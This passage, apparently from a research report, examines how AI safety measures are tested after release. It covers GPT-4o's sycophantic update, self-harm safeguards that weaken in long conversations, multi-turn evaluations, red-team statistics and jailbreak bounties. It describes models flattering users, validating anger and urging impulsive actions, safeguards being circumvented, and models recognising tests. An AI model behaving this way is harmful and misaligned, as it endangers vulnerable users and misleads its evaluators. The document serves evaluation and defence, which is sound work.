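One team had agreed to measure groundedness, meaning how well the customer's documents support the chatbot's answers. A member asked what the team would do if the score came out at 0.5. The best plan she got was to "monitor for trends", and when she asked whether they would pull the product over bad scores, nobody answered. She worried that the team would ignore results they did not like. The team had never decided which score was unacceptable or what they would do in response, so better diagnosis would not have solved the problem.

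The difficulty of finding a problem's cause is a poor reason not to test a safety measure. If a test shows that a crisis filter has begun to miss many more conversations, the company can often restore the previous version or switch off the affected feature, then look for the cause. There is no such obvious first step when someone comments that a chatbot seems patronising.

Van der Maden and colleagues recruited through professional networks, social media and conferences, and acknowledge that this may have brought in people already interested in evaluation. Teams that had given up on formal testing may be missing from the sample. The figure of 17 out of 19 therefore does not show how common the gap is across the industry, but it does show that the gap affects people who take testing seriously.

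### Three meanings of competence

People who say that a company lacks the competence to test its safety measures may mean that its staff do not understand the harm, that its staff do not know how to measure it, or that nobody has the authority to act on the result. A company can have any one of these problems without the others, and hiring an expert who addresses a different problem will not help.

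Understanding the harm usually takes knowledge from outside software engineering. The chatbot team, for instance, did not recognise its own condescension. Nine of the 16 people Gao and colleagues interviewed worked with other specialists, such as lawyers, on AI failures, but another complained of having no AI safety specialist to ask.

Experts do not always agree either. Li and colleagues interviewed a benchmark maker working on mental health who found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to identify harm. He organised training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labelling before their judgements were consistent enough to use. Some other interviewees thought such disagreement was partly inherent to safety, since people from different cultures find different things harmful. A company then has to choose whose judgement its measure should follow, which more research cannot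 settle.

Measurement is a separate skill that a psychiatrist may lack. In the study by van der Maden and colleagues, 13 of the 19 practitioners had trouble defining what to measure or what a good result would be, and some were unsure whether a score of 40% was good or bad. The start-ups without explicit criteria had much the same problem. Measurement is probably the easiest skill to bring in from outside, because sampling and scoring work in a similar way whatever the harm.

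More training for testers would not secure time, money or executive support for evaluation. An expert who understands a harm and measures it well may still have to persuade someone else to delay a launch, because the authority to do so comes with a position in the company. Ten of the 19 practitioners described having to campaign within their organisations to get time and money for evaluation. One said that when problems were found late in development, the response was to go live and deal with them later, and that nobody would ever invest in fixing them. A third of the technical leaders who answered Gradient Flow's survey complained of too little sponsorship or priority from executives.

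### What the samples cannot show about frontier developers

None of these percentages describes the companies that train the most capable models. Gao and colleagues deliberately studied people who build on existing models, as did van der Maden and colleagues. Lu and colleagues surveyed start-ups, only six of which had reached large-scale deployment. Gradient Flow surveyed people from many industries, including healthcare and education, and does not single out frontier developers. Li and colleagues do not name their participants' employers.

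Frontier developers have far more resources than start-ups. A start-up whose developers test as a side task could not run the tests of live ChatGPT traffic that OpenAI has published, so a start-up's shortage of money or data is weak evidence of why a frontier developer might skip a test.

Wealthy companies still face some obstacles to testing. Van der Maden and colleagues cite earlier research by Nahar and colleagues at Microsoft, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses from people adding language models to the company's products. Manual testing took up 76.6% of the teams' testing effort, and only 36.3% had proper ways to evaluate their systems. Van der Maden and colleagues also describe a team at Google that wanted to know whether its AI-generated podcasts were entertaining, but found that ordinary rating scales could not measure this. Google trains frontier models, so even companies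 with experts have difficulty with measurement.

Frontier developers may well face as much pressure to release quickly as start-ups do, since their competitors also release new models every few months. Staff who find faults could also lack the authority to act on them, because a larger company has more managers between the person who finds a fault and the person who can withdraw a product. No survey evidence supports either possibility. To test these possibilities, researchers would have to ask staff at these companies which safety measures they had tested since launch, what the tests had found, and who had decided what to do about the results.

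## ChatGPT in 2025: two safety failures found in use

OpenAI has published accounts of two failures that came to light while the public was using ChatGPT. In April 2025, an update made the chatbot excessively agreeable. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures for users at risk of self-harm could become less reliable in long conversations. Unlike the surveys, these accounts include a frontier developer's own explanation of what went wrong. However, OpenAI chose what to disclose, and both accounts lack figures that an outside investigator would want.

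### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was a model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. An update in April 2025 made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that, as well as flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

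OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they saw that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed its standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The sycophancy came from changes in training. OpenAI has a model write replies, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The main signal was in effect a safety measure, but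 nobody seems to have tested it as one.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline tests of the model's personality and of skills such as maths and coding. Its safety tests, which could block a release, mostly covered harm by malicious users and high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced staff tried the model by hand, and a small number of users tried it in an A/B test. None of these tests specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

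Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But offline results were good, and users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the model, which it later described as "the wrong call".

User ratings were a poor way to judge the update. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its A/B tests count the same kind of rating, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If training on ratings had taught the model to flatter people, a test based on ratings would tend to reward the flattery. OpenAI did test this update in use, since the A/B test ran on live users, but the test measured whether people liked the replies, which is weak evidence of whether the replies were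 good for them.

One simple, direct test would have been to show the model the same business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and check whether its feedback changed.

OpenAI does not say how often its testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out to be harmless, so it is unclear whether always acting on such unease would be a good rule. A company that stopped every update over a vague feeling would also hold back improvements to safety. But OpenAI could have delayed this update, without cancelling it, for long enough to find out what the testers had noticed.

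OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to the launch process and planned a trial phase for volunteers in some cases. It also said it would announce small updates and explain their known limitations. Most of these changes apply before release, and none commits OpenAI to repeating the tests on a schedule afterwards.

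Lack of money probably does not explain this failure, since OpenAI was already paying for several kinds of test and for research on related problems. OpenAI mentions no deadline in its account. The missing test was a gap in method that left the testers with no measurement to compare with the ratings. The decision to launch had more to do with whose evidence counted. Some people at OpenAI could sense the problem, but their opinion could not stop the release. A company competing for users has an incentive to trust what users like, but nothing in the account shows that competition affected this decision. OpenAI does not disclose how large the A/B test was, how long it ran, or whether the update harmed anyone.

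### Days where GPT-4 had months

The Financial Times reported in the same month that OpenAI had sharply cut the time for safety testing before release. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which summarises the report, evaluators had days to test new models, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. A current tester called the change reckless, and some researchers inside the company said OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said of the developers, "they're all in a rush."

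OpenAI replied that it still prioritised safety, through automated tools and tests on nearly final models. Automation is a reasonable approach for tests that someone has already designed, because a computer can run thousands of prompts in the time a person takes to read a few dozen replies. It does not help with faults that nobody has thought to test for, such as sycophancy in GPT-4o. Tests on a nearly final model can also miss changes from the last round of training.

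There is little evidence connecting the two stories. The complaints in the Financial Times were about OpenAI's most powerful new models and dangerous capabilities, whereas the GPT-4o update was one of a series of adjustments to an existing product. None of the tests run on the update checked for sycophancy, so six more months of the same tests would not have measured it. The best argument for blaming haste is that extra time might have helped the expert testers work out why the model felt wrong.

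### Self-harm measures in long conversations

The second failure was not tied to a single launch or followed by a rollback. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, published on 26 August 2025, described several layers of protection in ChatGPT. Since early 2023, OpenAI had trained its models to refuse to give instructions for self-harm and to respond with empathy. The models were also meant to direct people who expressed suicidal intent to a helpline, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in Britain. Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, blocked replies that went against this training. During very long sessions, ChatGPT suggested a break.

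OpenAI then acknowledged that these protections worked more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly give a helpline when a user first mentions suicide but, after many messages over a long period, give an answer that the training was supposed to prevent. OpenAI also said that its classifiers had let through some content they should have blocked, usually because they rated it as less serious than it was. The two faults are worse together because the classifiers are meant to catch bad replies when the training fails.

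OpenAI published the post in the same month that Maria and Matt Raine, a California couple, sued it for wrongful death. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*, they allege that ChatGPT assisted in the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. OpenAI's admission about long conversations in general does not establish what happened in Adam's case. OpenAI wrote that "recent heartbreaking cases" had prompted it to publish sooner than planned, but it did not name any.

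OpenAI said it had learned of the weakness "over time", which could mean through a planned test, staff reading conversations, user complaints or the cases themselves. It did not give a failure rate or say how long a conversation must be before the problem begins.

### Why short test prompts miss the problem

A single-prompt test consists of one message and one reply. In a long conversation the model has many chances to fail, and one bad reply may be enough to do harm. If *p*ₜ is the probability that reply number *t* is the first bad one, given that all the earlier replies were good, the probability of at least one bad reply in a conversation with *n* replies is:

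$$P_n = 1 - \prod_{t=1}^{n}(1 - p_t)$$

A single-prompt test estimates only *p*₁. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is bad, however long the conversation is. The model scores 99.9% on the test, yet about 18% of conversations with 200 replies contain a bad one. Now suppose its training degrades, as OpenAI described, and the rate rises to one in 200 after the first 100 replies. About 45% of these conversations then contain a bad reply, but the single-prompt score is still 99.9%.

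Real results show a similar gap. When Anthropic gave its models single requests involving clear risk, Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately 97.2% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.5, 98.6%. For whole conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic reported 56% and 86%, according to *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026). Length may not explain the whole difference, since the conversations may also have been harder in other ways. But someone who saw only the single-request scores would have thought the older model nearly as safe as the newer one.

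### The results of October 2025

OpenAI's October 2025 update to GPT-5 raised the model's offline scores on mental health and emotional reliance. The Decoder reported that the share of the model's suicide-related responses that followed OpenAI's rules also rose, from 77% to 91%. Outside experts reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found that GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer problematic answers than GPT-4o.

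In August, OpenAI said that GPT-5 reduced poor responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o, but that figure did not show how many poor responses remained. The August version later scored 27% on deliberately difficult mental health conversations.

OpenAI reported that the updated model was more than 95% reliable in longer and more challenging conversations, the result most relevant to the August admission. The meaning of this figure depends on whether it counts replies or conversations. If it counts conversations, up to one in 20 of these difficult exchanges still includes a bad reply. If it counts replies, and each has an independent 5% chance of being bad, only about 60% of ten-reply conversations would have no bad replies. Without a score for the earlier model on the same conversations, the figure also does not show how much the update helped.

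City AM's *ChatGPT* raised a different doubt, about how often the chatbot's interventions prevent harm. The scores measure only whether ChatGPT gave the response OpenAI's rules recommend.

### Distress spread across a conversation

Peart and colleagues tested what happens when signs that a user is in trouble come out gradually. With three community mental health support workers in London, they wrote nine scenarios around the same 21-message conversation, in which a user asks for help with everyday tasks such as cooking or replying to a friend. Each scenario contained five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. One sign was a mention of poor sleep in an apology for replying slowly.

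The researchers put all five signs in the last message, or one in every fifth message from the first to the last. They then compared the model's final reply with the response that the support workers expected, which ranged from gently suggesting help to setting the task aside. Two of the support workers set this standard independently and agreed in 15 of 18 cases. Elsewhere the researchers used the weaker of the two expectations. These are the shares of final replies that met the standard:

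| Model | Signs together | Signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

GPT-5.5 at least gently suggested support in 71% of the conversations where the signs were spread out, so it ignored the user less often than the 3% might suggest. But the support workers wanted a firmer response in eight of the nine scenarios, and they hardly lowered their expectations when the signs came one at a time.

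Both versions of the conversation were the same length, so the experiment isolates the effect of spreading the signs out. It does not measure the fault OpenAI described in August, where a user states an intention openly and the model responds worse later. Peart and colleagues argue that developers' reported improvements come from conversations in which users state their distress clearly. This criticism is fair for the mental health score they mention, but they do not discuss OpenAI's separate result for long conversations.

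They also did not test ChatGPT itself. They reached the models through an API, with no standing instructions and with reasoning (extra computation before a reply) turned off. Soon after its August admission, OpenAI had announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published a month or two before the Oxford tests, described updates meant to pick up subtle signs of risk over time. ChatGPT may therefore do better than the table suggests, though sending a conversation to a reasoning model helps only if the system has recognised it as sensitive.

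A Claude model graded the replies, and the two Claude models did best, which is another reason for caution. The first author scored 80 replies without knowing how the signs had been presented, and agreed closely with the automatic grader. Any favouritism would also matter less for the main finding, which compares replies from the same model.

A university team ran more than 7,400 of these conversations, although cost led them to repeat each test 30 times instead of 100 for the three most expensive models. OpenAI could easily afford such an experiment and was working with more than 90 physicians, so a lack of money or expertise is a poor explanation for the August failure. A gap in method is a better one, since tests made of short prompts would have missed the fault. Priorities probably mattered too. In May 2025, OpenAI wrote that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not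 been a primary focus. If the company did not expect users to confide in ChatGPT for hours, it had little reason to test conversations of that length.

Whether time or incentives also contributed depends on when OpenAI first knew about the weakness. If it found the weakness shortly before August, it disclosed it quickly. If it had already known for a year, the problem would have been the slow repair, which a better test would not have fixed.

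### Multi-turn tests in 2026

By late 2026, developers themselves were warning about single-prompt tests. On 13 November, Anthropic, the company behind Claude, published *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), which gives advice on designing, running and reporting safety evaluations. Anthropic wrote that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". It uses these evaluations to decide whether a model is ready for release and which safety measures should accompany it, so its advice is largely about testing before release, though a developer could run the same tests again afterwards.

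People often obtain harmful information by escalating gradually. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company as saying that a model that handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth". Business Standard describes an example from Anthropic in which a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question may look harmless, but together they reveal an intention to target vulnerable people. Anthropic therefore grades the entire conversation and fails the model if any reply is inappropriate. In the notation above, this estimates *P*ₙ instead of *p*₁. Scores from conversations of different lengths are therefore not comparable, because a longer conversation gives the model more chances to fail.

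Anthropic also warns against relying on refusal rates. A model that declines every question about suicide would get a perfect refusal score while leaving a person in crisis without help.

The tester also has to decide who plays the user. Peart and colleagues used a fixed script, so every model received the same messages, but the user could not react to the replies. If a model asked how the user was feeling, the next message might be about pasta. Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user and respond to the model being tested. This is more realistic, but the conversations then differ, and a worse score may only mean that the simulated user pushed harder. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) deals with this by measuring the pressure on the assistant separately from the safety of its replies. It also continues the conversation after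 the first unsafe reply, which shows whether the assistant recovers.

*CompanionSafe* (2026) tests chatbots that act as companions by having a simulated user press them for a particular kind of harmful behaviour. It runs 1,300 dialogues at each of four lengths (one, three, five and seven turns). Comparing the lengths shows whether risk grows during a conversation, but even seven turns is very short. Peart and colleagues note that real conversations can run to thousands of turns over several weeks.

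Tests that use longer conversations usually include fewer of them. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for researchers applying for its grants, suggests at least 1,000 distinct items for a simple single-prompt test but only 100 for a complex multi-turn one. A model that behaves well 95% of the time will usually score between about 91% and 99% on a test of 100 conversations, so a moderate decline after an update could easily go unnoticed. Repeating each conversation reduces the variation due to the model's randomness but does not make the scenarios more varied. The guidance also tells researchers not to test through an API when measuring a risk in a consumer chatbot. Outsiders who follow this advice have to use the product as the public does, which makes large tests harder to run.

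Anthropic's free tool Petri can do some of this work by generating multi-turn scenarios and testing models in them. *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added 70 scenarios and changes meant to make it harder for models to recognise that they are being tested.

A developer can make its tests closer to real use by starting from real conversations. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes taking conversations from the company's products, removing identifying details and having different models continue from the same point. OpenAI could test the self-harm measure this way by taking a conversation that had already run to 200 messages and checking how a new model answers the next one, without waiting for a user to get that far with it. The earlier replies would still be the old model's, so the test could not show whether the new model would have let the conversation reach that point. OpenAI uses the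 method to study whether its models behave as intended in general, and lists longer interactions among the areas where it is still expanding its tests.

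## The cost of re-testing a safeguard against misuse

ChatGPT's self-harm measures failed people who mostly were not trying to defeat them. A safeguard against misuse has to withstand users who are trying to defeat it and may keep trying for weeks. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could test such a safeguard before release and continue testing it afterwards. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer in the example is hypothetical, but the procedure is detailed enough to show which costs recur with every update.

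### Measuring how much effort a safeguard demands

The hypothetical developer has an AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it answered every request. A novice means someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests, adds classifiers that check requests and replies, verifies users' identities and bans the accounts of users who misbehave. It wants to show that these safeguards keep the expected harm below a set threshold.

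Before release, specialists write a set of harmful requests that represent what a novice would need. The developer then pays a red team to try to get them answered, and records how long each tester spends and how many requests succeed. Each reply gets a score between 0 (no help) and 1 (as helpful as a version of the assistant without safeguards). The result is a curve for each tester that shows how long it takes to get a given number of answers.

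Account bans would leave testers less time to look for weaknesses, so the developer keeps their accounts open and adds time to a tester's record whenever a real user would have been banned. A second team works out how much time to add. It needs to do this only once for a given set of identity checks, so this is one of the few steps that the developer does not have to repeat after updating the model.

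### From effort to risk

Knowing that a safeguard costs an attacker 40 days does not tell a developer whether that is enough. Clymer and colleagues answer this with an uplift model, which estimates how much harm the assistant adds to what would happen without it. For any version of the assistant, including none, the expected yearly harm is:

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts a year, and *D* is the expected damage if one succeeds. The function *f*(*t*) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after time *t*. The uplift is *R* with the guarded assistant minus *R* with no assistant.

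Safeguards enter the model as lost time. Suppose a novice with an unguarded assistant has a 5% chance of success after 20 days and 200 requests. If getting those 200 answers past the safeguards takes another 40 days, the novice reaches the same 5% only after 60 days, and many will have given up by then. With 20 attempts a year, an average success rate of 0.1% without the assistant and 0.2% with the guarded one, the assistant adds 0.02 successful attacks a year. If the unguarded version would raise the rate to 2%, it would add 0.38. (All of these numbers are invented.)

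Most of the inputs come from expert surveys and tests of what the AI model can do without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues call their version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, though they think an uncertain model is usually more helpful than none. They also warn that very cautious estimates could "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. If the AI model's abilities have not changed, re-testing mainly means measuring again how much time attackers lose to the safeguard.

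### Testing and responding after release

The developer releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. It keeps the red team working after release, for months if necessary, because far more people can then look for weaknesses and share what they find. If an evaluation predicts that the risk will pass the threshold, within a month the developer repairs the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricts access.

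The developer has to act on a forecast because risk can grow within a month. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden collapse of the safeguards after someone releases a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past them for a wide range of requests. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because novices still needed time to carry out an attempt. A developer that responded within one month would have acted in time.

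Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the month is an arbitrary placeholder. It would be far too slow for an attack that takes a few days, and they leave such attacks as an open problem. The argument also depends on a red team that is more skilled than the novices and wants to succeed. Clymer and colleagues recommend that testers hold no shares in the developer, because a tester who would profit from the release has a reason not to try hard.

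Clymer and colleagues consider the method practical for developers and suggest variations that take less work. Paying skilled people is probably the largest recurring expense. At an assumed $100 an hour, five full-time testers would cost about $1 million a year, which a frontier developer could easily afford.

### How many trials a rare failure takes

A developer may also want to know how often a safeguard fails on a single request. Suppose it fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A developer that sees none can rule out, with 95% confidence, any *p* that would have made such a clean result less than 5% likely. The largest value it cannot rule out is:

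$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To show with 95% confidence that a safeguard's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. This estimate is 3 divided by the failure rate, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the exact number as 29,956. The largest of the eight public test suites in that study has 2,100 items, so a perfect score on it shows only that the rate is below about 1 in 700.

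Whether that is enough depends on the harm. If users send a million dangerous requests a year, a safeguard that fails once in 700 requests lets about 1,430 through, and one that fails once in 10,000 lets 100 through.

The next table shows what the trials would cost, using illustrative figures of $0.05 for a chat, $20 for an agent task, and two minutes for a person to review each result.

| Test | Trials | As chats | As agent tasks | Human review |
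|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate below 1 in 100 | 300 | $15 | $6,000 | 10 hours |
| Rate below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $150 | $60,000 | 100 hours |
| Rate below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $1,500 | $600,000 | 1,000 hours |
| The same, every month for a year | 360,000 | $18,000 | $7.2 million | 12,000 hours |

Practitioners at the NIST workshops complained about cost in general, but the cost depends heavily on the type of product. Even a small company could pay for the chats. Reviewing them all by hand would cost much more, because it would take 12,000 hours, or about six people working full-time for a year. For agents, running the tasks is itself so expensive that a product team might reasonably settle for ruling out a rate of 1 in 100.

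Monthly updates add to the cost of testing because they make old results less useful. If the system never changed, the developer could run 2,500 trials a month and have the 30,000 it needs by the end of the year. Once the developer changes the model or the filter, the earlier trials are results from a different system.

A good safeguard can also fail this test by chance. If the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the target, a run of 30,000 trials still has about a 26% chance of producing at least one failure. The chance that all twelve monthly runs have no failures is about 3%. A developer could plan from the start to allow one failure per run, but each run would then need about 47,400 trials, which would cost roughly $950,000 in agent tasks.

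Trials are often not fully independent, because testers tend to write many versions of the same prompt, and a model that handles one version well will probably handle the others well. If prompts come in groups of ten with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, the standard correction that Kaur uses divides the number of trials by 1.9. The developer would need about 57,000 prompts to learn as much as from 30,000 independent ones.

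Sampling several replies to each prompt has a similar effect. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model, which reported that four of 328 prompts produced a reply judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt, so readers cannot tell from the count of four what share of the 1,640 replies were harmful. That share would have been more useful, because replies are what users receive.

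### Why the bound fails against attackers who adapt

The calculation also assumes that real requests resemble the test requests, which may not hold once attackers adapt. Suppose a safeguard blocks all 30,000 prompts in a test, but an unusual technique missing from the test gets past it almost every time. The developer's estimate of 1 in 10,000 may be right for the prompts it tested, but it is far too low for attackers who know the technique. Testing more prompts of the same kind would not fix the estimate.

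Kaur points out that an expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last, has carried out only one trial. To run a second trial, the developer has to start again with a different tester who knows nothing of the first.

A single red-team campaign can still be very informative. Kaur gives the example of a procedure that succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems but only 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a system, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to shift the odds between failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 by the same factor. At the illustrative prices, those tests would cost $220 for chats or $88,000 for agent tasks, while an expert working for 40 hours at $100 an hour would cost $4,000. A good red team may therefore be cheaper as well as more realistic for testing agents.

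However, a developer must know how good its testers are, which it can measure by having them attack a system it knows to be weak. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. Without that figure, an outsider who reads that a red team found nothing cannot tell whether the safeguard was strong or the testers were poor. The 90% and 10% figures are also invented, and real teams' success rates may differ much less between weak and strong safeguards.

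### Errors in grading

Automatic grading would avoid most of the human review, but a grader that overlooks failures makes the safeguard look better than it is. If the grader misses one failure in five at random, 30,000 trials with no detected failures support an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 8,000, and the developer needs 37,500 such trials to restore a bound of 1 in 10,000. If the grader always misses one kind of dangerous answer, more trials will not reveal those failures.

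False alarms are easier to handle. A grader that wrongly flags one safe reply in 1,000 will produce about 30 false alarms in 30,000 trials, even if the safeguard is perfect. Counting them as real failures would make the failure rate appear to be ten times the target, but one person could check all 30 in an hour.

The developer can test the grader on replies already known to be harmful, which it can generate under tight security with an unguarded version of the model. If the grader catches 300 out of 300, its miss rate on such replies is probably below 1%. Reviewing those 300 replies and the 30 false alarms would take 11 hours instead of 1,000. This shorter review is a valid substitute only if the 300 replies resemble the failures that a guarded system would produce.

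Kaur notes that a stricter grader, which counts borderline replies as failures, will find a higher failure rate in the same model. A developer that changes its definition of failure between two monthly tests can no longer compare the results.

### Testing with and without the safeguards

Testing a model without its safeguards also shows how much of a good result is due to them. In March 2025, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, argued in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies should report tests of their models with and without safeguards. They reasoned that a model with few dangerous abilities might be safe to release even if it rarely refused harmful requests. A highly capable model that always refused them would be dangerous if someone stole it or got around the refusals. A company that tested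 only one version could not tell which kind of model it had.

Researchers tested the knowledge and safeguards of four models that were already public. They first measured each model's knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice questions on chemistry, mild enough that the models almost never refused. This was a substitute for testing unguarded versions, which the companies kept private. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1 scored highest, at 70–75%. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as realistic requests and kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe. GPT-4o complied with about 50% of these, while o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with 10–15%.

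With only 39 questions, GPT-4o's 50% has an uncertainty range of about 34% to 66%. GPT-4o still did clearly worse than the other models, but this result is weak evidence of its failure rate outside chemistry. In a later summary, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), the FAR.AI team called its thresholds for acceptable results arbitrary and said the study was not a formal safety evaluation. The study is better evidence that outsiders can compare released models cheaply than that any of these models was safe.

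AI developers differed in what they reported at the time. Anthropic had tested versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that seldom refused requests, but had not reported how well the safeguards worked. Google had tested Gemini 1.5 only with its safety measures in place. OpenAI had published both kinds of result for o1.

Those findings no longer describe Anthropic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that attacks succeeded 86% of the time against an unguarded model and 4.4% of the time against one guarded by the first version of the company's classifiers. The 86% shows that the attacks were strong enough to test the classifiers. Without that figure, the 4.4% could be the result of weak attacks.

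A few dozen trials are enough to detect a difference that large, so comparing the versions with and without safeguards costs little. Comparing this month's safeguard with last month's is harder because the change is usually small. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,700 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. That comes to about $370 for chats at the illustrative price, or $148,000 for agent tasks.

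### Short windows for outside testers

Third-party evaluators face limits on time and model access that money alone will not solve. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some had only days to study a new model, when they used to have weeks. Researchers often shared a single API connection with a usage cap. If four teams equally shared a cap of ten chats a minute, a team that wanted to run 30,000 chats would need more than eight days.

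Harder tests are becoming more expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a cybersecurity test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. He said that information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. A set of 20 would therefore cost $1–2 million before anyone had tested a model.

After a model's release, an evaluator can buy ordinary access and take as long as it likes, although the next update may arrive before it finishes. It still has to bear the cost of building a test, but can spread that cost over several models as long as developers do not train on the questions. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, said testers get short windows and limited access before release because companies let them in voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side." An evaluator that depends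 on a company for early access to its next model may also be reluctant to publish bad news about the current one.

### What developers already test after release

Some developers pay people to attack safeguards already in use. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) lists "continuous assessment" of the safeguards' effectiveness among its aims. It offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful questions about biology. Participants receive free access to a copy of the company's latest model with the same classifiers as the public version, so their results apply directly to the product.

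OpenAI has run similar schemes since July 2025, when its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to attack the safeguards of ChatGPT agent, which the company had already released. It did the same for GPT-5 that September. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned its GPT-5.5 bounty into an ongoing private programme that covers GPT-5.6 and later models, and doubled the top reward to $50,000. These programmes are strong evidence against a general claim that developers stop testing safeguards at launch.

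A bounty costs the developer much less than a standing red team because the developer pays prizes only when someone succeeds. In a public challenge to break a demonstration version of Anthropic's classifiers, 339 people sent more than 300,000 chats and four teams earned a total of $55,000, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. That is about 18 cents a chat in prizes, though Anthropic also had to pay for staff and computing. The demonstration was not a released product, and the chats were not independent trials because participants learned from their failures.

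A bounty saves money but provides less information. If nobody wins, the safeguard may be strong, or few skilled people may have taken part. Clymer and colleagues suggest that a bounty could serve as the continuing test in their safety case, but the developer would have to record how long participants spent and how many requests they got answered. The OpenAI and Anthropic programmes focus on universal jailbreaks in biology, so they would miss a gradual rise in ordinary failures or a weakness in another field. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) sets five questions and requires participants to keep their findings secret. Anthropic also requires confidentiality, which is sensible for dangerous techniques but means that outsiders learn little about the results.

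Government institutes also test safeguards more than once. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, after the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had together spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. Three days later, the US government restricted foreign access to the model after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic could not verify users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), CAISI then tested both the old safeguards and a new classifier before access returned on 1 July.

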